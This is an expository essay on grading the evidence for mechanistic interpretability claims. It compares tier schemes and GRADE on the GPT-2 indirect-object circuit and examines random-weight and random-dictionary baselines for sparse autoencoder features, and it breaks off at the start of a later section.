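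The reversal would change the verdict on the invented claim. After the third stage, the researchers had shown necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency and a large effect. That fits the table's entry for Triangulated, although they had not yet tried a second type of method. *Verdict Anatomy* has the usual order but different requirements. It accepts specificity and consistency as "partially addressed" for the third tier, and its entry for Triangulated doesn't explicitly require a second method either.

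Published claims also get different grades in different places. The website's definitions of the verdicts use these four as examples, and its case studies then grade them again:

| Claim | In the definitions of the verdicts | In the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than circuit | Mechanistically supported | Causally suggestive |
| Copy suppression heads | Mechanistically supported | Causally suggestive |
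| Docstring circuit | Underdetermined | Causally suggestive |
| Gender bias circuits | An illustration of Disconfirmed | Proposed, or between Proposed and Causally suggestive |

The Greater-Than circuit, which Hanna and colleagues described in 2023, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a year later than 32. Two Mechanistic Validity pages differ on both the evidence for the circuit's sufficiency and the grade. *Case Study* rates sufficiency as partial because running the circuit by itself was not the main method. *Internal Validity* reports that the circuit was run by itself and recovered about 89 percent of the behaviour, well above the 70 percent threshold.

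The lower grade still fits the rules better, because the third tier requires both reliability and specificity, and the case study records no confidence intervals and only partial evidence of specificity. Copy suppression heads, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat by mistake. Without them the model repeats itself more but otherwise works about as well, so Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of these heads marks specificity as passed. It lists sufficiency as partial and reliability as not reported, which again rules out the third tier.

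A strict reader could put both claims even lower. A result without a variance estimate fails Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M1 — Reliability*, and the weakest-type rule keeps a claim with unreliable measurement at Proposed. So the same evidence on the Greater-Than circuit can support any of the three lowest tiers, depending on which page the grader follows.

The docstring circuit helps a model complete the documentation of a Python function. It might track which name belongs to which argument, or just copy whatever is in a certain position. A grader could reasonably rate claims about which heads matter in the circuit as Causally suggestive, and claims about what those heads compute as Underdetermined. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit gives a verdict of Causally suggestive and treats the uncertainty about what the heads compute as a weakness in interpretation. Its *Case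 Study* of gender bias circuits gives a verdict of "Proposed to Causally suggestive", which is harder to defend because the upgrade rules allow no position between tiers.

It is also unclear whether any claim has reached the top tier. Mechanistic Validity states that no published interpretability paper has reached Validated, but its *Case Studies* lists two results from toy models there, one on modular addition and one on how networks pack many features into few neurons. The difference may come from how strictly a claim has to satisfy each type. *Layers Overview* counts a type as satisfied only when a claim meets all of its criteria. One interpretive criterion requires researchers to report how many other circuits perform about as well, and according to *Interpretive Validity* no published paper does so, which would leave the top tier empty. The definition of Validated refers only to each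 type's "primary criteria", which could allow the toy-model results, but it doesn't identify which criteria are primary.

The labels are also inconsistent. In *Interpretive Validity*, V2 means that the evidence matches the level of description, but in the requirements for Triangulated, the fourth tier, it means that discovery procedures agree. A reader who looked up V2 in *Interpretive Validity* to check a claim for Triangulated would run the wrong test.

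Careful editing could fix most of these problems, and none of them refutes the idea of tiers. For now, calling a claim "Mechanistically supported" under this scheme means little unless the grader states which definition they used.

### What justifies the thresholds

The threshold for reliability is 0.7. *Measurement Validity* takes its definition from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with the accuracy of tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences and not measurement error:

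$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the errors. The website justifies the threshold on the grounds that an instrument below 0.7 contributes more noise than signal. By its own formula, noise exceeds signal only below 0.5. At 0.7, the true variance is more than twice the error variance. The mistake may come from squaring 0.7, which gives 0.49, just under half. Squaring turns an ordinary correlation into a share of variance, but reliability is already a share of variance.

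The formula also works only when there are several things to compare. When a psychologist gives a test twice, the true scores vary from person to person. A single circuit has only one true score, so $\sigma_T^2$ is zero and the reliability is zero, however precise the measurement. Researchers could instead compare the individual heads and check whether the ones that matter most on one set of prompts also matter most on another, but the criterion doesn't specify this.

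*Measurement Validity* offers a more practical alternative, a 95 percent confidence interval no wider than 0.10. *Criterion M1 — Reliability* sets the limit at 0.05, which it calls "reasonable" without giving a source. If the 80 percent recovery in the invented example had an interval from 76 to 84 percent, it would meet the first limit but not the second. Meeting either limit would show little about whether the measurement is accurate, because an instrument can give the same wrong answer every time, as Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* points out.

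A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum in psychology. Paperguide's *Validity vs Reliability* describes a 2025 journal analysis that found suspiciously many reported values at exactly 0.70, which suggests that some researchers adjust or select results until they reach the minimum. This is weak evidence, since it is a second-hand summary on a company blog. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* claims that the framework "cannot be gamed", because more evidence of one type can't make up for a lack of another. That rule prevents one way of inflating a grade, but interpretability researchers could still reach the minimum by choosing favourable prompts.

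Other thresholds conflict or lack a stated basis. *Internal Validity* requires a component to be more necessary for its own task than for a related one (a ratio above 1.0), and calls a ratio above 3 strong. *Verdict Tier 2* requires a "selectivity index" above 10 or a "meaningful" separation between tasks. If the index is the same ratio, the invented circuit's score of 5 is strong under *Internal Validity* but meets *Verdict Tier 2* only if the grader finds the separation meaningful. The model verdict in *Verdict Tier 3* reports an index of 14.2 without a source, although *Internal Validity* states that no published circuit paper has reported a formal specificity ratio. The model verdict in *Verdict Tier 2* would apparently fail its own tier, because removing random heads eliminates 0.12 of the behaviour and the limit is 0.05.

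The threshold for overlap between methods is easier to defend. The website recommends a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 for circuits of up to 20 components. Two random sets of 20 heads from a model with 144 would share about three heads, for a similarity of less than 0.1. Two methods are very unlikely to pass by chance, though the calculation does not show that 0.5 is a better cut-off than 0.4 or 0.6.

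Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* calls its requirement to state in advance what would refute a claim "aspirational but enforceable going forward", and the same is true of most of the numerical cut-offs. GRADE's cut-offs are partly conventions too, but researchers have measured how often GRADE raters agree and whether highly rated estimates hold up. Nobody appears to have tested Mechanistic Validity in either way. Checking agreement would take little work, since several people could grade the same published circuits separately. Testing whether claims in higher tiers hold up better would take longer, because someone would have to grade the claims before other groups tried to replicate them.

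## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 under each scheme

Researchers have studied the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small more than any other circuit in a language model. Several groups have retested it, so a grader can use their results as well as the original paper.

### The task and the 26 heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using both orders for the first two names. They call the order in this example ABBA, and the order with the first two names swapped BABA.

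They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model. The prompts differ, and its accuracy measure may also be stricter, requiring the right name to outscore every other word, including common ones like "the", and not just the wrong name.

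GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of them carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discount the one that appears twice, and output the other.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the word after it |
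| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

### What Wang and colleagues patched and ablated

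Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran a normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only one chosen target, such as the final scores or another group of heads. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the path mattered. They found the name movers first, then the S-inhibition heads that direct the name movers' attention, and then the heads that detect the repeated name.

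They also tested some of the roles in the table. The three name movers copied the name they attended to more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from prompts that reversed the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both. The following formula fits the results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

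$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads carry the correct position and −1 if they carry the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is defined the same way for the name's identity, but is 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing both position and identity made the model favor "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name is, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

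To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This removes information about the particular names but keeps the grammar. They left the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, unchanged. The remaining circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, or 87 percent of it.

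That figure can't show that these are the right 26 heads. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, or about 97 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit $C$ contains everything the model $M$ uses, then removing any set of heads $K$ from both should have the same effect:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

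Here $F$ is the average logit difference. The circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or one of the groups in the table. But a search for the sets that produced the largest gaps between the circuit and the model found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

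Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design prompts that fool GPT-2 Small. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should make it pick the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while repeating "John" once more instead lowered it to 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but they concede that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

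### Faithfulness under other tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although their hypothesis also specified the connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median recovery rose well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. Other changes lowered the score, including ablating at every token position and replacing heads' outputs with those from a single other prompt instead of an average. BABA prompts scored consistently higher than ABBA prompts.

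The result depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, which gave substantially lower percentages on the real data. The percentages also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points.

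Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Setting heads' outputs to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit must supply it to pass. Replacing the outputs with their averages over other prompts with names leaves that information in place, so the two methods test different claims, though neither is wrong.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the circuit through three strict statistical tests, and it failed all of them:

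- **Equivalence:** a circuit that matches the model should score higher than it on about half of the prompts. This one did so on 24 percent.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's scores should no longer track the full model's. They still did (p = 0.01), so some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of them with little effect on faithfulness.

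The equivalence test is strict because it ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that recovered 99 percent of the logit difference on every prompt would fail because it never scored higher than the model. Comparisons with random circuits are more informative. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90 percent of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. However, when the replacement activations came from prompts with other names, removing the circuit did more damage than removing all of the model's connections, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by removal alone.

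### A misleading direction in layer 8

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used the same task to show how patching can find a mechanism that the model doesn't use. They looked for a single direction in the activations that carries the position of the repeated name. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher changes only that part of the activations:

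$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ come from different prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe this case, in which $v$ mixes a direction disconnected from the output with one that is normally inactive.

A toy network with three internal numbers shows how this happens. For an input $x$, the numbers are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input. Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The internal numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5. The network therefore seems to store its input along the patched direction, but it normally uses only the third number.

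Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for a direction in GPT-2 Small's layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. Patching the direction they found removed 46.7 percent of the logit difference, but only 13.5 percent once they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference in favour of the right answer. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the method found a direction with an even larger effect, which is a strong reason to doubt that such directions reveal anything the model learned.

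One alternative is that the MLP really carries two position signals that cancel out, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because they expect to find such directions in nearly any MLP between two communicating components.

The experiment supports one link in the circuit and doesn't count against the 26 heads. Intervening on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads write, removed 140.7 percent of the logit difference and made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8 percent of cases. Removing the part of the direction that the name movers can't read barely weakened the effect. The test prompts used new names, objects and templates.

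### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) later searched for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the same task, using its own measure of sufficiency and a threshold of 0.9. GPT-2 Small needed three heads. Five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, each needed two, and only one pair was sufficient in each model. The three heads do not replace Wang and colleagues' 26, because the measures differ, but the results show that the size of "the circuit" can vary greatly with the definition of sufficiency.

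*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) removed small sets of directions, which it calls cores, instead of heads. In GPT-2 Small, removing the core at the second mention of the repeated name lowered a measure of success to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the core at the end of the prompt left it at 0.83. In five other models, including LLaMA-3.1, neither removal alone brought the measure close to chance at the smallest core size, but removing both lowered it to 0.55 or less. Wang and colleagues' duplicate-token heads and name movers act at these two positions, so a different method supports the general outline of their account.

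The evidence on other kinds of prompts is mixed. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) found no significant difference between templates in GPT-2 Small on one of its two measures of faithfulness. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on two-person prompts had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. An algorithm found that circuit and kept only 5 percent of the model's connections, so the difference is weak evidence about how the 26 heads would do.

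### Rung and gap score

In Joshi and colleagues' codebook, path patching and mean ablation are rung 2 methods, and "the circuit" is rung 3 wording. The claim that these heads are the circuit for indirect objects is therefore one rung above the methods used to support it.

A gap of one is the better reading, because the codebook's formula defines necessity for a single prompt, while Wang and colleagues averaged over many. A coder could argue for no gap, since the codebook puts necessity tests on rung 3, and Wang and colleagues checked that every head in the circuit contributed at least 1 percent of the logit difference. The gap would be the same if the circuit had passed the completeness test, because the score depends only on the kind of experiment.

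### The Mechanistic Validity tier

Mechanistic Validity's case study rates the circuit "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". The scheme has no half-tiers, so the grade is Causally suggestive. The main obstacle to the third tier is specificity, because nobody had checked whether ablating the 26 heads also damages related abilities, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. The case study also finds no confidence interval for the 87 percent.

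Several of its supporting details are wrong. The 87 percent is the share of the logit difference that remained after ablating everything outside the circuit, not the fall after ablating the circuit, as it states. It presents the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads as a guess based on layer order, although Wang and colleagues patched that path directly. It lists random heads as their baseline, but their baseline was the 13-head circuit, and the random circuits came from Shi and colleagues. It also cites Miller and colleagues for faithfulness "below 50%", a figure they don't state in their text.

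The grade stays the same after these corrections, though for different reasons. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads compensated. Shi and colleagues removed the whole circuit, which gives better evidence of necessity. The scheme would lower the claim to Proposed if the effect vanished under a more suitable ablation. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored lower when the replacement activations came from single prompts, but Shi and colleagues also used such replacements, and the circuit still clearly outperformed random circuits.

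The case study grades interpretation more leniently, rating it "Strong" overall. It accepts that the evidence matches the claim about an algorithm, but its own table of interventions shows no valid evidence at that level. It also reports that other researchers have found different circuits for the task that are about as faithful. A stricter grader would mark interpretation as partial. The case study's criticism that nobody had systematically varied the strength of an intervention is now out of date, because *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) has since swapped two of the name movers at seven strengths, from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap.

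### GRADE's domains, translated

There appears to be no published translation of GRADE's domains for interpretability, so the one below is original and has no more authority than one grader's opinion. The claim being rated is that GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects with this 26-head circuit. The threshold is 70 percent recovery, borrowed from Mechanistic Validity. The evidence starts with a rating of high, as evidence from randomised trials does, because the researchers chose which heads to ablate.

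| Domain | Meaning for a circuit | Evidence here | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Researchers fit and test the explanation on the same prompts, or lack controls | Same templates for both, but other groups have retested the circuit | None |
| Inconsistency | Reasonable ablation methods disagree | Recovery ranges from below 87 percent to well above 100 | Down one |
| Indirectness | The prompts or measurements differ from what the claim covers | Nearly all prompts come from templates, while the claim covers English in general | Down one |
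| Imprecision | The confidence interval crosses the threshold | No published interval, but probably a narrow one | None |
| Publication bias | Failed circuits and contrary tests stay unpublished | Several unfavourable tests have appeared | None |

The result is low certainty. In GRADE's standard wording, GPT-2 Small "may" identify indirect objects with this circuit.

Imprecision matters less here than in medicine because prompts are easy to generate. If the middle half of the results spans 50 points and the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation is about 37 points. A test on 500 prompts would then have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 points either way, so an interval around 87 would stay well above 70. More prompts from the same templates would narrow the interval further, but the claim would be no better supported for ordinary text.

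Indirectness is the hardest domain to judge. The evidence comes from templates rather than natural text, and faithfulness is a stand-in for what the claim is about. A circuit can reproduce the right answers when everything else is ablated even if the intact model relies partly on other heads, as the failed completeness test suggests it does. Medical trials have the same problem when they measure extra heartbeats instead of deaths. A grader who lowered the rating once for the templates and again for the stand-in measure would reach a rating of "very low".

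The translation also leaves out that inconsistent trials usually give different estimates of the same quantity, whereas zero ablation and mean ablation partly measure different things. Lowering the rating is fair only because the claim doesn't specify the type of ablation.

### What rewording changes

Suppose the researchers claim only that the 26 heads are "a circuit sufficient on these prompts under mean ablation". Each part of the new wording removes an objection:

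- **"A circuit"** allows for others, so the 13-head version is no longer a problem.
- **"Sufficient"** drops the suggestion that the model uses nothing else, so the failed completeness test no longer counts against the claim.
- **"On these prompts"** removes the step to natural text.
- **"Under mean ablation"** removes the disagreement between methods, provided the paper also states that it ablated whole heads at specified positions.

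| Wording | Gap score | Mechanistic Validity tier | GRADE exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The circuit" for indirect objects | 1 | Causally suggestive | Low |
| "A circuit sufficient on these prompts under mean ablation" | 0 | Causally suggestive | High |

The gap disappears because "sufficient" is rung 2 wording. In the GRADE exercise, both reasons for rating down disappear, so the claim rises two levels without a new experiment. The remaining uncertainty favours the claim, since Miller and colleagues found that recovery increases when researchers average over more three-name prompts.

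The narrower claim stays at the same tier under Mechanistic Validity. It does better on interpretation, but the third tier still requires evidence of specificity and reliability. The second tier also requires evidence of necessity, even for a claim that is only about sufficiency.

The reworded claim is safer but much less useful. It gives a reader no reason to expect the same heads to matter in a news article, or even in a sentence with three people. The researchers could instead claim only the best-supported part of the mechanism, which is that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name and that this largely determines which name the model outputs. Wang and colleagues' experiments with reversed signals and the direction Makelov and colleagues found after layer 8 both support this narrower claim, which also predicts the effect of changing the signal.

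## Sparse autoencoder features and the lower grades

Many interpretability claims are much smaller than the one about the indirect-object circuit. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), looks at one of its features and states that the feature represents some concept, such as anger or deadlines. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places SAE features as a class in its lowest tier, Proposed, because the usual evidence for them includes no causal test.

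How much a result should count depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false. For a claim $C$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\neg C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

Suppose that 80 percent of the features that reflect something the model learned get a convincing description, and 75 percent of the other features do too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.07, so a convincing description raises the probability that a feature reflects something learned from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. Researchers can estimate the 75 percent figure by running the same method where the claim has to be false, for example on a network with random weights.

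### Top examples and scored descriptions

The evidence usually starts with the inputs that activate a feature most, and a language model now often writes the description from these. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated each feature most. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 test passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The score is the share of correct guesses, so chance is 0.5.

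A coherent feature can score poorly on such a test. One feature in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, was active on pound, euro and dollar signs, but its automatic description mentioned only the dollar sign and scored 0.38. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out more generally that these scores mix the quality of the description with the interpretability of the feature.

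A wrong label can also score well. Suppose a feature detects the word "due" and its description is "deadlines". Most passages with "due" concern deadlines and most random passages don't, so guesses based on the description would nearly all be right. Passages with phrases such as "due to rain", or passages about deadlines that don't use the word, would expose the mistake. A high score is therefore evidence that the description predicts when the feature is active in ordinary text, but it doesn't establish that the feature represents the concept.

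### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings that turn tokens into activations, with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

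Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right words were marked in a passage. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. Random weights scramble "dog" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for it and a language model can easily describe that direction. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

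$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, while in random models it generally stayed lower. The SAEs had found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the description scores didn't register it.

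The overlap was also weaker in small models, where random networks scored relatively low. Because the scores are averages, they can't discredit any particular description. A "dog" feature in a random network really is active on "dog". But the experiment undermines the inference that a feature with a good description reflects something the model learned in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar control to probes. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for testing many places at once. SAE research runs the same risk. If someone tests 131,072 features for an association with a concept at the 5 percent level, about 6,500 will pass by chance.

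The paper compares a probe on the trained network with probes on 100 randomised versions. If $k$ of the random versions do at least as well, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{101}$$

so at most four of them may match the trained network if the result is to be significant at the 5 percent level. For the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, probes at every layer easily beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. For the coordinates of places in a small Pythia model, the last layers did, even though the random versions kept the trained embeddings.

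Much of the information about parts of speech is already in BERT's embeddings and survives layers with random weights, so the test measures what training the layers added. The results therefore don't imply that BERT's other layers lack this information.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE instead of the network (Gemma-2-2B). One baseline had fixed random feature directions. Another had fixed random patterns for activating each feature. A third let the directions move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

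The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). For descriptions and edits, the close matches are less damaging than they look, because they come from the third baseline, which isn't very random. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so this baseline still has plenty of room to learn.

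The stricter baselines did noticeably worse on both tests. When the activating patterns were random, only about 30 percent of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. In the editing test, a researcher copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages the two results, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Fully random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE.

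Fully random directions kept up with trained features only in probing, where both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues argue that, among tens of thousands of features, some will track a concept by chance. Their results are good evidence against trusting a single-feature probe. They are weaker evidence against trusting descriptions and edits, provided that researchers report how a strict baseline did on the same test.

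### Features of the model or of the dictionary

Random baselines can't show whether the model uses the units an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. For each feature in a larger SAE, they looked for a similar direction in a smaller one. Adding the features without a close match generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so these features carried information it had missed.

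*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* puts the share of missing features at about a third. The share was higher in one pair of SAEs that Leask and colleagues describe. Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 (43 percent) had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these unmatched features was active on the phrase "make sure".

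Other features turned out to be combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first SAE, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by chance.

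SAE training encourages such combinations because it rewards having few active features. Suppose a network handles three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, while one with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger SAE will therefore tend to learn a "blue square" feature. That feature's top examples could all be blue squares, and its description could be perfect, even though the network has no unit for blue squares.

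Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right units. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all the directions were equally common, three kinds explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3). The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK found 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Real features also occur together in ways this test didn't include.

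Researchers can also test whether a feature still tracks its concept on different data. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and others and by Heindrich and others, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. The second examined whether features for answerable questions carry over to other data. If the unanswerable questions in one dataset are longer, a feature for length will look like a feature for answerability until someone tries it on another dataset. Poor transfer is therefore a reason to doubt the label, though the feature may still detect something real.

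### Control and use

Steering changes what the network does, so it provides a kind of evidence that top examples and descriptions can't. In a research note, Google DeepMind reports that a single SAE feature for anger in GPT-2 XL steered better than an earlier steering vector in at least one respect and worse in none. Results for weddings were mixed, and the SAE's reconstruction of the wedding vector steered slightly worse than the original.

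If adding a direction makes a model angrier, and random directions of the same size don't, then the direction controls anger under the tested conditions. Whether the model uses that direction when it writes an angry reply of its own accord is a separate question. For small changes, a linear approximation shows the difference. Let $g$ be how strongly a model's refusal score responds to each activation, $d$ a direction of length 1, and $\Delta h$ the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Then

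$$\text{effect of steering by } \alpha = \alpha\,(g \cdot d)$$

$$\text{normal contribution of } d = (g \cdot d)\,(d \cdot \Delta h)$$

Control depends only on $g \cdot d$, whereas use also requires the model's activations to move along $d$ when a prompt is harmful.

Suppose two perpendicular directions, A and B, both have $g \cdot d = 0.5$. Harmful prompts move the activations by 6 units along A and not at all along B. Adding 6 units of either direction raises the refusal score by 3, so a steering experiment can't distinguish them. But only A normally contributes to the difference in refusal score between harmful and harmless prompts, and its contribution is 3.

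A researcher can tell the two apart by running harmful prompts and setting the activations along each direction to their average on harmless prompts. Refusals should fall for A and stay the same for B. If they don't fall for A, other components may have compensated, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit.

Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts the claim that a direction affects refusal on the same rung as evidence from a steering experiment, and the claim that the direction "represents" refusal one rung higher. Mechanistic Validity is stricter. It keeps a claim in its lowest tier, Proposed, until there is evidence of necessity, which even a well-controlled steering experiment doesn't provide. That rule makes sense for claims about mechanisms, but it underrates claims about control, because an engineer who needs a reliable way to make a model refuse doesn't have to know whether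 the model normally refuses by the same mechanism.

### The case for inspection

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 1* states that a low tier "is not a criticism" and that a claim can stay there indefinitely without being wrong or uninteresting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for much stricter statistics but exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

Cost is one reason to accept weak evidence at this stage. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that automatically describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Running controlled ablations on every feature would take far more work, mostly on features that nobody needs to understand.

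Inspection can also reveal things that nobody planned to test for. Heap and colleagues noticed informally that many SAE features were active on only one or a few tokens. This led them to measure entropy, which separated trained networks from random ones where the standard scores had not. In the currency example, anyone who reads the activations can see that the feature covers pounds and euros, but can learn from the score of 0.38 only that something is wrong.

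Inspection is much less useful for determining which hypotheses are true. Korznikov and colleagues inspected the best features of their partly random SAEs and found some apparently abstract ones, for future deadlines, measurements and kind words. A researcher who had seen only those features would have had no reason to suspect that the SAE was partly random. The defence therefore holds for a description that its author presents as a hypothesis, but not once another paper or a monitoring tool relies on the description as a finding.

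Mechanistic Validity requires a Proposed claim to include the causal experiment that would raise it to the next tier, which takes one sentence and tells readers what is missing. But its rule for refuting such claims goes too far. A claim counts as Disconfirmed if, for example, a probe is equally accurate on a random direction. That result shows that the probe's accuracy was not evidence for the claim, but the feature might still represent the concept, so the claim should go back to being untested.

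## Arithmetic networks and induction heads at the top grades

An intervention shows that a component makes a difference, but several explanations can usually account for that difference. Researchers can narrow them down by testing new predictions, or by comparing results from methods that would fail for different reasons.

### What prediction and triangulation add

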